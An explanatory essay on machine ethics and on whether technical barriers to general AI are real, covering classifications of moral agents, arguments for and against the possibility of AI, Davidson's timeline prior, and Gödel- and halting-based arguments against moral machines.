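# Technical barriers to AI, and machine ethics without a forecast

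## Moral machines, general AI and the question of when

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build machines that take moral considerations into account. In the loosest sense, a moral machine is one that weighs such considerations when choosing what to do or say. People disagree about what more a machine needs to count as moral, and this explains much of their disagreement over when moral machines will arrive.

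The idea of building morality into machines is older than the field of machine ethics. In the 1940s Isaac Asimov began publishing stories about robots that had to obey three laws: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey humans, and protect yourself, with earlier laws taking priority. Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. Researchers first met to discuss building ethical machines in 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) lists some of the work presented there: a learning program that applied duties that allow exceptions to cases of informed consent, a way of mechanising the logic of obligation, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions, and a tool for using cases to analyse rules. Colin Allen, a philosopher, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at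 Yale, then wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), the first book to survey the field.

Fairly mundane developments prompted all this. Driverless trains were running in London, Paris and Copenhagen, and hundreds of engineers in different companies were building parts of systems that no single person fully understood. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases in between. A person on the telephone lifted the block, but no human had decided to refuse him. Allen and colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

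Machine ethics deals with what machines themselves do, whereas computer ethics, an older subject, deals with what people do with computers, such as copying work they have not paid for or collecting private data. Machine ethics also goes further than asking engineers to notice the values they build into a product, because a designer can examine her assumptions carefully and still fail to provide for a situation she never thought of.

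### Kinds of moral agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field its best-known classification of ethical agents in 2006. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his later version for general readers, starts with the weakest kind. Ethical impact agents are things whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, as when a cash machine checks the account and gives out the right sum. Explicit ethical agents can pick out the moral information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example of these from fiction, and chose Asimov's robots. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can do all this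 and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something).

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, and that one machine may be of several kinds at once. An agent of any kind can also behave unethically. A home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam is an implicit unethical agent, with its bad behavior built in. Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit agents. He thought implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones too ambitious, at least for now.

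By 2015 the roboticist Alan Winfield thought he had an explicit agent in his laboratory. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) he describes a robot that simulates each possible next action, estimates the consequences, and chooses by fixed rules for minimising harm. Winfield held that this counts as reasoning about ethics. He also called the robot an "ethical zombie", because it cannot choose to behave otherwise and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. If he is right to call it explicit, the category is very wide and includes both a simple harm-avoiding robot and Asimov's talking servants.

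Winfield also defined full ethical agents differently from Moor. In his summary, they can make moral judgements and justify them. Moor already expected justifications from explicit agents, and thought that asking for them was the best way to test such machines. He reserved "full" for beings with consciousness and free will. The difference hardly mattered in 2015, but it matters more now that programs produce moral justifications on request. These programs have come some way towards full agency on Winfield's short definition, but it is not obvious that they have made any progress on Moor's.

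Some philosophers deny that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are agents at all, as Wandmacher (2016) argued in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*. This seems plainly right for the watch, but it is less clear for a machine that chooses among actions nobody listed in advance. Moor's scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

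Wallach and Allen distinguish operational from functional morality by what a machine's designers can foresee. According to Wallach's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and design it accordingly. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, meaning it must process moral considerations itself when choosing what to do. For example, the designers of a robot that looks after elderly people can foresee that a patient will sometimes refuse medication and write the response in advance, but they cannot do this for everything that happens in a private house. Whether operational morality is enough therefore depends on the machine's surroundings as much as on the machine.

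The distinction rests on two scales, autonomy (what a machine has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what it can take in and use when it decides). *Machine Morality*, Yale Scientific's profile of Wallach, gives the examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Temperature is not much of a moral consideration, but the thermostat illustrates the two scales. A machine can be high on one scale and low on the other. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity, while the reverse is true of a program that teaches medical ethics.

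### Three things called a moral machine

People use "moral machine" to mean at least three things: a program that gives advice, a system that acts within moral limits, and an embodied being that is a full moral agent. The answer to when moral machines will arrive is different for each.

A machine counsellor advises people on what they morally ought to do. It needs no body or power to act, because the person it advises decides what to do. Programs that answer moral questions already exist, and anyone with a phone can consult one. How good their advice is remains an open question, and answering it requires evidence about the advice, not a prediction of when such machines will arrive.

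Systems that act within moral limits are developing gradually, and some, such as cash machines, have met a low standard for decades. Nobody can say when systems will meet a higher standard without first specifying the task and the standard. Moor expected robots to make some ethical decisions well and others badly, and gave disaster relief as an example. The human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, which destroyed much of New Orleans in 2005, was badly coordinated. A machine that tracked supplies and decided whom to help first might do that job better than people did, but be useless for any other task.

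An embodied full moral agent would perceive, act and answer for its actions, as an adult human does. Moor thought this unlikely in the foreseeable future, "if at all". Winfield warned that progress at the lower levels of the scale did not mean the top level was near. The scale "is not linear", he wrote, and full agents would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence. If full agency requires consciousness and free will, people could still disagree about whether a machine was a full moral agent after engineers had finished building it.

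People can want machines to make moral decisions without wanting them to be moral agents. Wallach (2010), reading aloud from *Moral Machines*, said that a machine might make acceptable moral decisions even if nobody could ever hold it responsible for them, just as chess programs win tournaments without ever getting credit for it.

Some writers mix these meanings. As an example of a bold prediction they were not making, Allen and colleagues described walking, talking machines that would replace the people we now turn to for moral guidance. The example combines the ability to give moral guidance with a physical body, which giving guidance does not require.

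### Why morality seemed to need general AI

General AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, whether or not it works the way a brain does. The definition does not require consciousness or good character, so a general AI could reason about right and wrong as well as any person and still behave badly or fall short of Moor's full ethical agent.

Moral competence may depend on general AI because moral decisions draw on many other abilities and kinds of knowledge. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, points out that even the utilitarian rule of choosing whatever does the most good overall, which looks like arithmetic, would require extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. People also rely on emotion and on understanding what others believe and intend. Moor thought computers' lack of common sense was probably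 the most serious objection to the whole project.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made the point more sharply in a public reply to Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*. Dancy wrote that general criteria cannot settle whether somebody was negligent. People competent with the concept can judge each case, and a slight change in the situation can change the verdict. He added that this is true of appropriate behaviour in general, not only of morality. Allen agreed, and gave this as one reason to think that enthusiasts underestimate what general AI will take.

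If that is right, a machine will not have fine moral judgement until it has fine judgement of other kinds. But if machines do acquire good general judgement, the intellectual part of moral judgement should come with it, without anyone having to write down the rules. Dancy suggested that connectionist machines, now usually called neural networks, might learn from cases under guidance, much as children do, and that engineers might then copy what one machine had learned straight into another. He objected to building machines that follow moral principles, which he thought nobody had any idea how to do, but he had no objection to trying to build machines with subtle judgement.

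The other reply is to narrow the task. Moor thought that a robot without common sense might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. After another decade and a half of research, *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) reached a similar position. It argues that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, but that moral machines may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case plays a smaller role. How well this works depends on whether anyone can define such a domain. Wallach has asked how a system would recognise that it is in a morally significant situation, or determine which facts bear on it. A machine whose safety depends on staying within a domain has to detect when it has left it, and this may take some of the broad understanding that the restriction was supposed to make unnecessary.

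In late 2026 the strongest AI systems are neural networks that companies train largely on huge amounts of text. They converse fluently, including about moral problems, write most kinds of software, prove new mathematical theorems, and can work at a computer for long stretches without supervision. Developers' methods for keeping them within moral limits are still imperfect. Robots are well behind. An article on Robohub in October 2026 reported that no robot system could yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish, and that even folding was a challenge. Folding a shirt is not an intellectual task, so general AI as defined here doesn't require it, but the robot helper in the home that much of the early writing had in mind would need to do it. People still dispute whether the best systems cover the full range of intellectual tasks.

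### The stance in three claims

The 2006 article also contains the classic statement of an attitude that many later writers on moral machines share. "We're not futurists", Allen and colleagues wrote, adding that they did not know "whether the apparent technological barriers to AI are real or illusory". They had no interest in predicting whether anyone's counsellor would ever be a robot, preferring to start from the technology of the day. Three separate claims are at work in this attitude:

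1. It is uncertain how difficult general AI is.
2. Predictions that moral machines will arrive soon are contested.
3. People can discuss the ethics of such machines anyway.

Evidence could in principle settle the claim about difficulty, since it concerns the technology. The claim about predictions is about what people believe, and it was certainly true when the field began. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with human-level intelligence between about 2020 and 2050, based on a computational theory of the mind and Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. By contrast, Allen wrote in 2011 that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old", and the word dates from a play of 1920. Moor called the chance that robots could soon make competent ethical decisions across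 a wide range of situations "undoubtedly small". People can disagree about something the evidence settles, so an ongoing dispute over dates does not by itself show that the difficulty is uncertain.

Allen and colleagues made a fairly narrow version of the claim that discussion can go ahead anyway. They were divided on whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. They agreed that one could ask how to make autonomous systems behave acceptably without settling that, and that the systems then coming into use already made the question worth asking. Yet their article also contained forecasts. They called the design of artificial moral agents "necessary and inevitable", denied that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate anyone, and thought it a safe bet that the catastrophe of the *Terminator* films would not happen by 2029. One can evidently decline to say when a robot counsellor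 will exist while relying on quite definite expectations about what other machines will and will not do.

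## What makes a technical barrier real, and how hard general AI might be

Allen and colleagues left open whether the barriers to AI are real or illusory. A real barrier can be defined as an obstacle that would remain however much effort, computing power and ingenuity people applied to it, within limits stated beforehand. The limits matter because an obstacle may be impossible to overcome by one date but not by a later one. Nobody could have flown to the Moon in 1900, whatever they spent, but people did in 1969. An apparent barrier comes from the methods, resources or tests of the day, and disappears when they change.

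### Four kinds of barrier

A task may be impossible in principle, meaning that no machine of a given type could do it even with unlimited time and memory. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Only a proof can establish a barrier like this, and someone has to check that the proof is about the task people care about. Turing's result rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but engineers manage to check their own programs without one.

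*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of theorems and conjectures about what AI cannot do. It sorts them into limits on deduction (such as Turing's), limits on induction (many theories fit the same finite evidence), cases where the data cannot distinguish between two explanations, trade-offs between goals that cannot all be met, and problems that would take too much time or memory. It finds that some of the theorems are too specific to be of much use and that others have hidden assumptions. For instance, one argument that advanced AI must be unexplainable treats an explanation as a formal proof, which is not what most people want from one. Many of the limits also apply to humans. People cannot infer the one true theory from finite evidence either, so that limit cannot be what keeps machines below the human level. A proof that general AI is impossible would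 have to show that people can do something machines cannot.

A task can also be possible but intractable, because every way of doing it would take far too long. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an early-2000s edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives an example. A computer with k bits of storage can hold 2^k programs, so the most intelligent one could be found by trying them all. This makes AI possible by definition, if AI means the best program that a given computer can run. But 300 bits, enough for about forty characters of text, allow more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe, which is far too many to try.

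To show that general AI is intractable, one must show that every method is too slow, not just a particular one. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have done this for AI that learns from data. They imagined an engineer who has examples of situations and what a person did in each. The engineer must find a program of limited length that responds acceptably more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that anyone who could do this efficiently could also efficiently solve a problem that theorists already considered intractable, which is to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than chance.

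Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof covers a different task, in which the engineer must succeed with examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Human-like AI only has to succeed with human behaviour, which is highly structured. People playing chess, for instance, follow the rules. The mathematics isn't specific to people, so the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but programs have been doing that since 2012.

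A particular case can be easy even if the worst case is hard, so inferring otherwise is a mistake. Guerzhoy gives the example of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list, but there is one for lists in which each condition involves only two variables. A sound proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable would need a mathematical definition of that behaviour. It would probably also have to account for learning systems' built-in biases, which may happen to suit the task. Another approach would be to look for some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn, but that part would have to bear on intelligence. Encrypting messages with a secret random key would not qualify, even though no machine can learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy did not prove that learning human-like behaviour is tractable either,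 so on this evidence the question is open.

Much of the doubt about general AI comes from the fact that nobody knows how to build it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) describes several versions of this doubt. Some sceptics see no clear path from existing systems to general AI, and some expect that methods that work on narrow tasks won't scale. Erik Larson argues that researchers are neglecting the hard work in favour of practical applications. A sceptic can support a claim like this by naming an ability and showing that every method people have tried on it fails, preferably with an explanation of why. This is evidence about existing methods, but it is evidence about future ones only if the explanation also applies to methods nobody has thought of yet. A sceptic who argues that it does is close to claiming that the problem is impossible or intractable.

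Lastly, people may know a method but lack the computing power, data, energy or money to use it. Showing such a shortage requires dated estimates of what the method needs and what is available. Such estimates are the easiest to check and the quickest to go out of date. They also depend on the method, since a better one may need a tiny fraction of the resources.

A proof that the relevant task is impossible would be a permanent barrier. The other barriers are real only relative to some limit, such as a deadline. The lack of a method is a real barrier for a company that has promised a product by next year, but it may matter very little for what can be built by 2060.

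### Barriers that are only apparent

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on background know-how that no set of rules can capture. According to the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, he was right that this is a problem for programs that reason from explicit facts and rules and cannot learn, but his criticism applied to that way of programming computers, not to machines in general. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later considered neural networks as well, and objected that these needed a human trainer to supply the right answers. By the time the chapter came out, researchers already had methods of learning without a trainer.

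A poor test can also create an apparent barrier. A program may know a subject but fail an examination because it cannot read the diagrams, and a model's score on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles can vary a lot with the software used to run the test. Researchers can check for this by changing the feature that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the failure persists. A test can also make a program seem more capable than it is. Turing proposed that a program should pass if it fooled a questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, fooled some people who didn't know they might be talking to a program, so fooling an unsuspecting person proves very little.

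People also redefine how difficult a task is after a machine has done it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the complaint that chess fell to "brute force rather than general cognition". That is a fair description of the chess programs, which were useless for anything else, and their success can show that chess needs less general intelligence than it seemed to. But if the only evidence that a task didn't require intelligence is that a machine has now done it, no machine could ever meet the standard. *Philosophical Foundations* makes the more modest point that people's first guesses about the mental processes behind a behaviour are often wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of expert predictions, such as whether a student would do well or a criminal would reoffend, and simple statistical formulas beat the experts in 19 of them.

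Some of the disagreement is only about words. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, while Russian has a word for swimming that also applies to ships. Naval engineers don't need to settle which usage is right. Whether a machine "really" makes moral judgements could also be a question about words, unless the person denying it can name something the machine will do worse as a result, or explain why the difference matters even if the machine does everything equally well.

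### Chalmers's two arguments

David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for his work on consciousness, gives two positive reasons to think general AI is possible in *The Singularity* (2010). They form the first stage of a longer argument about superintelligence. He concludes that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long, absent defeaters", by which he means within centuries.

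Defeaters are things that prevent intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest would be a defeater. Chalmers was careful not to count everything that might prevent AI, because the conclusion would then be the empty claim that there will be AI unless something prevents it. If people lack the ability to build AI, that is not a defeater, and the argument fails. He admitted that the line is blurry for resource shortages, which could count as either unfavourable circumstances or a lack of ability.

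The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

To emulate a brain, in this sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every organ other than the brain appear to do. Someone who thinks a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain can deny that the brain is a machine in this sense. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for this strong form of it. He adds that engineers might be able to emulate or create even nonphysical processes, and that the matter is not entirely settled.

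Dreyfus, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas all argued against the second premise. Dreyfus and Penrose claimed that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought, and Lucas that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his main reply is that it wouldn't matter if they were right, because the argument doesn't require the AI to be a computer. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. This reply preserves the conclusion but makes it less relevant to most people who ask about AI, because they want to know about computers.

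Another possible barrier is that the brain is too complicated to simulate. Chalmers took this up in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries. He thought it more than likely that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining internal structure of neurons and the large-scale organisation of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings, since some critics had said that intelligence depends on these. These figures, which he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates", are the weakest part of the argument. Even if a computer could simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, we would still need to know what resources this would take, and the second premise has to cover both the resources and the missing method. Emulation does have the advantage that people could copy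 the brain without first having a theory of intelligence, then study the copy.

John Searle and Ned Block have denied the third premise, arguing that an emulation could behave just like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he defines intelligence by behaviour, on the grounds that machines which behave superintelligently will transform the world whether or not they have minds. That definition is good enough for a machine counsellor, whose advice can be sound or unsound regardless of what is going on inside, but the objection still applies to Moor's full ethical agents, who must have consciousness and intentionality.

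The evolutionary argument is shorter. Its first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. Its second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, because evolution works without foresight and engineers can plan. One might object that evolution had supernatural help, that it needed a history too complex for anyone to repeat, or that it was enormously lucky. Chalmers responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept and moves most of the doubt to the first. The objection about luck, for example, becomes a reason to reject the first premise.

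Both arguments, like Michael LaChat's earlier case that AI is possible in principle, start from the fact that intelligent things already exist. This is strong evidence that intelligence is possible in principle, at least for physical systems of some kind, and it shows that intelligence can run on the modest resources of a human brain. It is much weaker evidence about how long it takes to find a method. Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The possible routes he listed included emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning, and the strongest systems of 2026 came from the last of these.

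### What our own evolution shows about difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, showed that luck is a more serious problem for the evolutionary argument than it looks. They compared two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with beings like us. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, because nobody is around to notice the planets where it failed. Because of this observer selection effect, the fact that we evolved may tell us nothing about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

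Whether it tells us nothing depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

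Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people in the story. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing the number then makes the odds even.

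If we apply self-sampling alone and take the reference class to be all evolved intelligent beings, our existence favours neither hypothesis, because on both of them every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence against its rival by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that many times more planets would have observers like us if it were true. Almost no evidence could outweigh this. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to self-indication, and anyone who accepts it can keep the evolutionary argument. But self-indication also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us should become certain that there are. This seems a good reason not to let it settle how hard AI is.

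Without self-indication, the evidence must be something the selection effect does not guarantee. We were bound to find that every step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. Something like convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently, has happened with intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, but octopuses developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also impressive. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

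So evolution probably did not need astonishing luck to get from a simple nervous system to the mind of a crow. The evidence is weaker for what came before and after. The wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, and nervous systems seem to have evolved only once. Only the human line has gone from the level of a crow to ours. This last stretch may be very hard, or the first species to complete it may take over the planet and prevent others from following. Octopus brains might also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level intelligence.

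The timing of evolution is another clue. Suppose that intelligence needed several hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Intelligence on Earth took about 4.5 billion years of a habitable period of perhaps 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, only about 21% of successful planets would have finished this early, and with a hundred steps, fewer than one in a billion. Earth therefore probably needed only a few hard steps, and the model implies that at most one fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

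This limits the number of hard steps, but any one of them could still be arbitrarily improbable. Brandon Carter, the physicist who devised the model, concluded from the same timing that intelligence is probably rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a habitable planet.

Even if evolution found intelligence easily, repeating the process on computers could take far too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that all living insects together have about 10²⁴ neurons, and allowed ten times as many for all animals. Simulating these neurons over a billion years of evolution, in a program that runs for one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary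 computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years or so, and at that rate a century of progress would only just reach the low end of the range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

This is an example of a resource barrier that depends on a method. Nobody built today's strongest systems by rerunning evolution, so the estimate did not apply to them. Arguing instead that a problem blind evolution solved is unlikely to be extremely hard for engineers requires a reason for confidence in engineers that evolution doesn't supply. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that the doubts about luck and complexity were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to emulation.

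### Davidson's prior

A different way to judge the difficulty of general AI is to ignore how it might work and ask how long similar projects tend to take. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, who learns each year only how much work and computing power went into the field and whether it has succeeded. He then asked what chance this person should give to success in the next year. Success meant a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

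In the simplest version each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A prior is what one believes about that chance before seeing any results. Let p be the probability one would have given to success in the very first year. In Davidson's preferred version, it is as if one had already seen 1/p imaginary trials, of which exactly one succeeded. After n real years of failure there has still been one success, now out of n + 1/p trials. So the chance for next year is

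1/(n + 1/p).

With n = 70, for the years from 1956 to 2026, and p = 1/50, the chance of success next year is 1/120. The chance of failing in every one of the next ten years is 119/120 × 120/121 × … × 128/129, which cancels to 119/129. The chance of at least one success in that time is therefore 10/129, or about 7.8%. With p = 1/300, the same calculation gives 10/379, or about 2.6%.

| First-year probability p | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
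|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

The top row uses the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for someone who knows nothing. It is absurd here, because in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten. The other rows all use the same history, yet their results differ by a factor of more than eight, which shows how much they depend on the prior. None of them is a current estimate of when general AI will arrive.

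Davidson chose p by looking at comparable projects. One group was 11 ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. Other groups included technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and thought anything above 1/50 hard to justify, but said that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

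Decades of failure should change one's estimate rather little if one already expected the project to be hard. If the yearly chance of success starts at 1/300, seventy failed years lower it only to 1/370. The record since 1956 is therefore not enough to justify thinking general AI very unlikely in the next decade. Someone who thinks so must also have thought it very hard to begin with or have other evidence.

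The more firmly someone holds a prior, the less each failure should lower their estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains the model in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) by comparing two people who both start at 1/100 and then see 100 failures. The first person's prior contains one imaginary success in 100 trials, so her estimate drops to 1/200. The second person's prior contains ten imaginary successes in 1,000 trials, so the estimate drops only to 1/110.

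The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted calendar years, his central estimate of the chance of success by 2036 was 4%. It rose to 8% when he counted percentage increases in the total work researchers had done, and to 15% when he counted percentage increases in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so each year contained more trials. His overall estimate, which allowed a 10% chance that such a machine is impossible, was 8%.

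The model leaves out most of what people argue about, including what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, which obstacles remain, and what researchers say about dates in surveys. It also treats the chance of success as the same every year, although a field that has just found a powerful method is surely in a different position from one that is stuck. In 2021, Davidson thought these omissions made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near general AI. They probably make the figures too low now that machines write most kinds of software and prove new theorems.

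The model also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Counting seventy years as failures means that no machine met the definition in any of them. Nobody would have disputed this for most of that period, but people now disagree about whether the best systems already cover the full range of intellectual tasks, and Davidson's calculation cannot begin until they settle that.

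## Mathematical arguments that machines cannot be intelligent or moral

Since the 1960s, several writers have used theorems to argue that machines cannot match the human mind, make moral decisions or learn to behave as people do. Their mathematics is mostly sound, but the premise that connects it to minds and morals is doubtful.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and strong enough for elementary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore never proves G, so G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that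 such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

In 1961 J. R. Lucas used this to argue that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. His premises were roughly these:

1. Everything that a given computer could ever prove follows from some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, there is a true statement G that the computer cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.

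Lucas concluded that for any computer, a mathematician can do something that computer cannot. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and used it to conclude that no algorithm can reproduce what the brain does.

Premise 3 is the crucial one. A mathematician can prove only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the computer can prove that too, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but the argument requires her to know this about a system that captures everything a person could ever prove. Nobody has written such a system down, and nobody could tell by looking at one whether it contained a contradiction. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that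 he thought were truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they were inconsistent.

Lucas answered that human contradictions are lapses. People give up a claim when they notice that it conflicts with another, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 0 = 1. But a program can also withdraw claims that conflict, and a person can correct contradictions as they come up without knowing that none are left.

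It may be impossible for any reasoner to have the self-knowledge that Lucas and Penrose need. David Chalmers argued this in his 1995 review of Penrose's second book on the subject, and his argument applies to humans and computers alike. In a simplified version, you are certain that all your beliefs are true, and you consider the sentence "I will never believe this sentence". If you believed it, it would be false. Since you are certain that you have no false beliefs, you conclude that you will never believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so you now believe it, which makes it false.

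People also face sentences, much like G, that they cannot consistently assert. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas". Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Gödel's theorem also does not cover reasoners that make mistakes. Turing made this point in 1947, when he told an audience that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". A neural network asked whether G is true can guess that it is, as people often do with mathematical statements before anyone proves them.

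### The halting problem and moral decisions

Turing's halting theorem has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, running forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about this program, so no such H can exist.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, turns the theorem against machines that infer their moral principles from data. He imagines a military drone with three commitments: destroy military targets, especially aircraft, minimise collateral damage, and respect international law. The drone decides to strike an airbase and locks its course. Civilians then gather beside the target, apparently as human shields, and the drone has to think again. If its calculation never ends, it will carry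 out the strike without ever having decided to go ahead. The argument has three premises:

1. A moral agent must be certain to reach a decision in every situation, in the time available.
2. A machine is not certain to do so unless some checker can establish it in advance.
3. By the halting theorem, no checker can establish it for a machine that learned its morals from data.

The argument depends on premise 3, which doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from writing only programs of a kind that always stop. The simplest method is a time limit, so that the drone turns away if it hasn't reached a decision after two seconds. An engineer can prove that this drone always acts within two seconds without knowing how it weighs civilians against aircraft.

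It is relatively easy to check whether a machine that learns from data will finish its calculations. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops. A language model repeats such a calculation for every word or piece of a word it writes, so capping the length of its answer guarantees that it stops. Passamonti is right that learned principles are hard to inspect. This makes the machine's decisions difficult to predict, but we can still tell whether it will finish.

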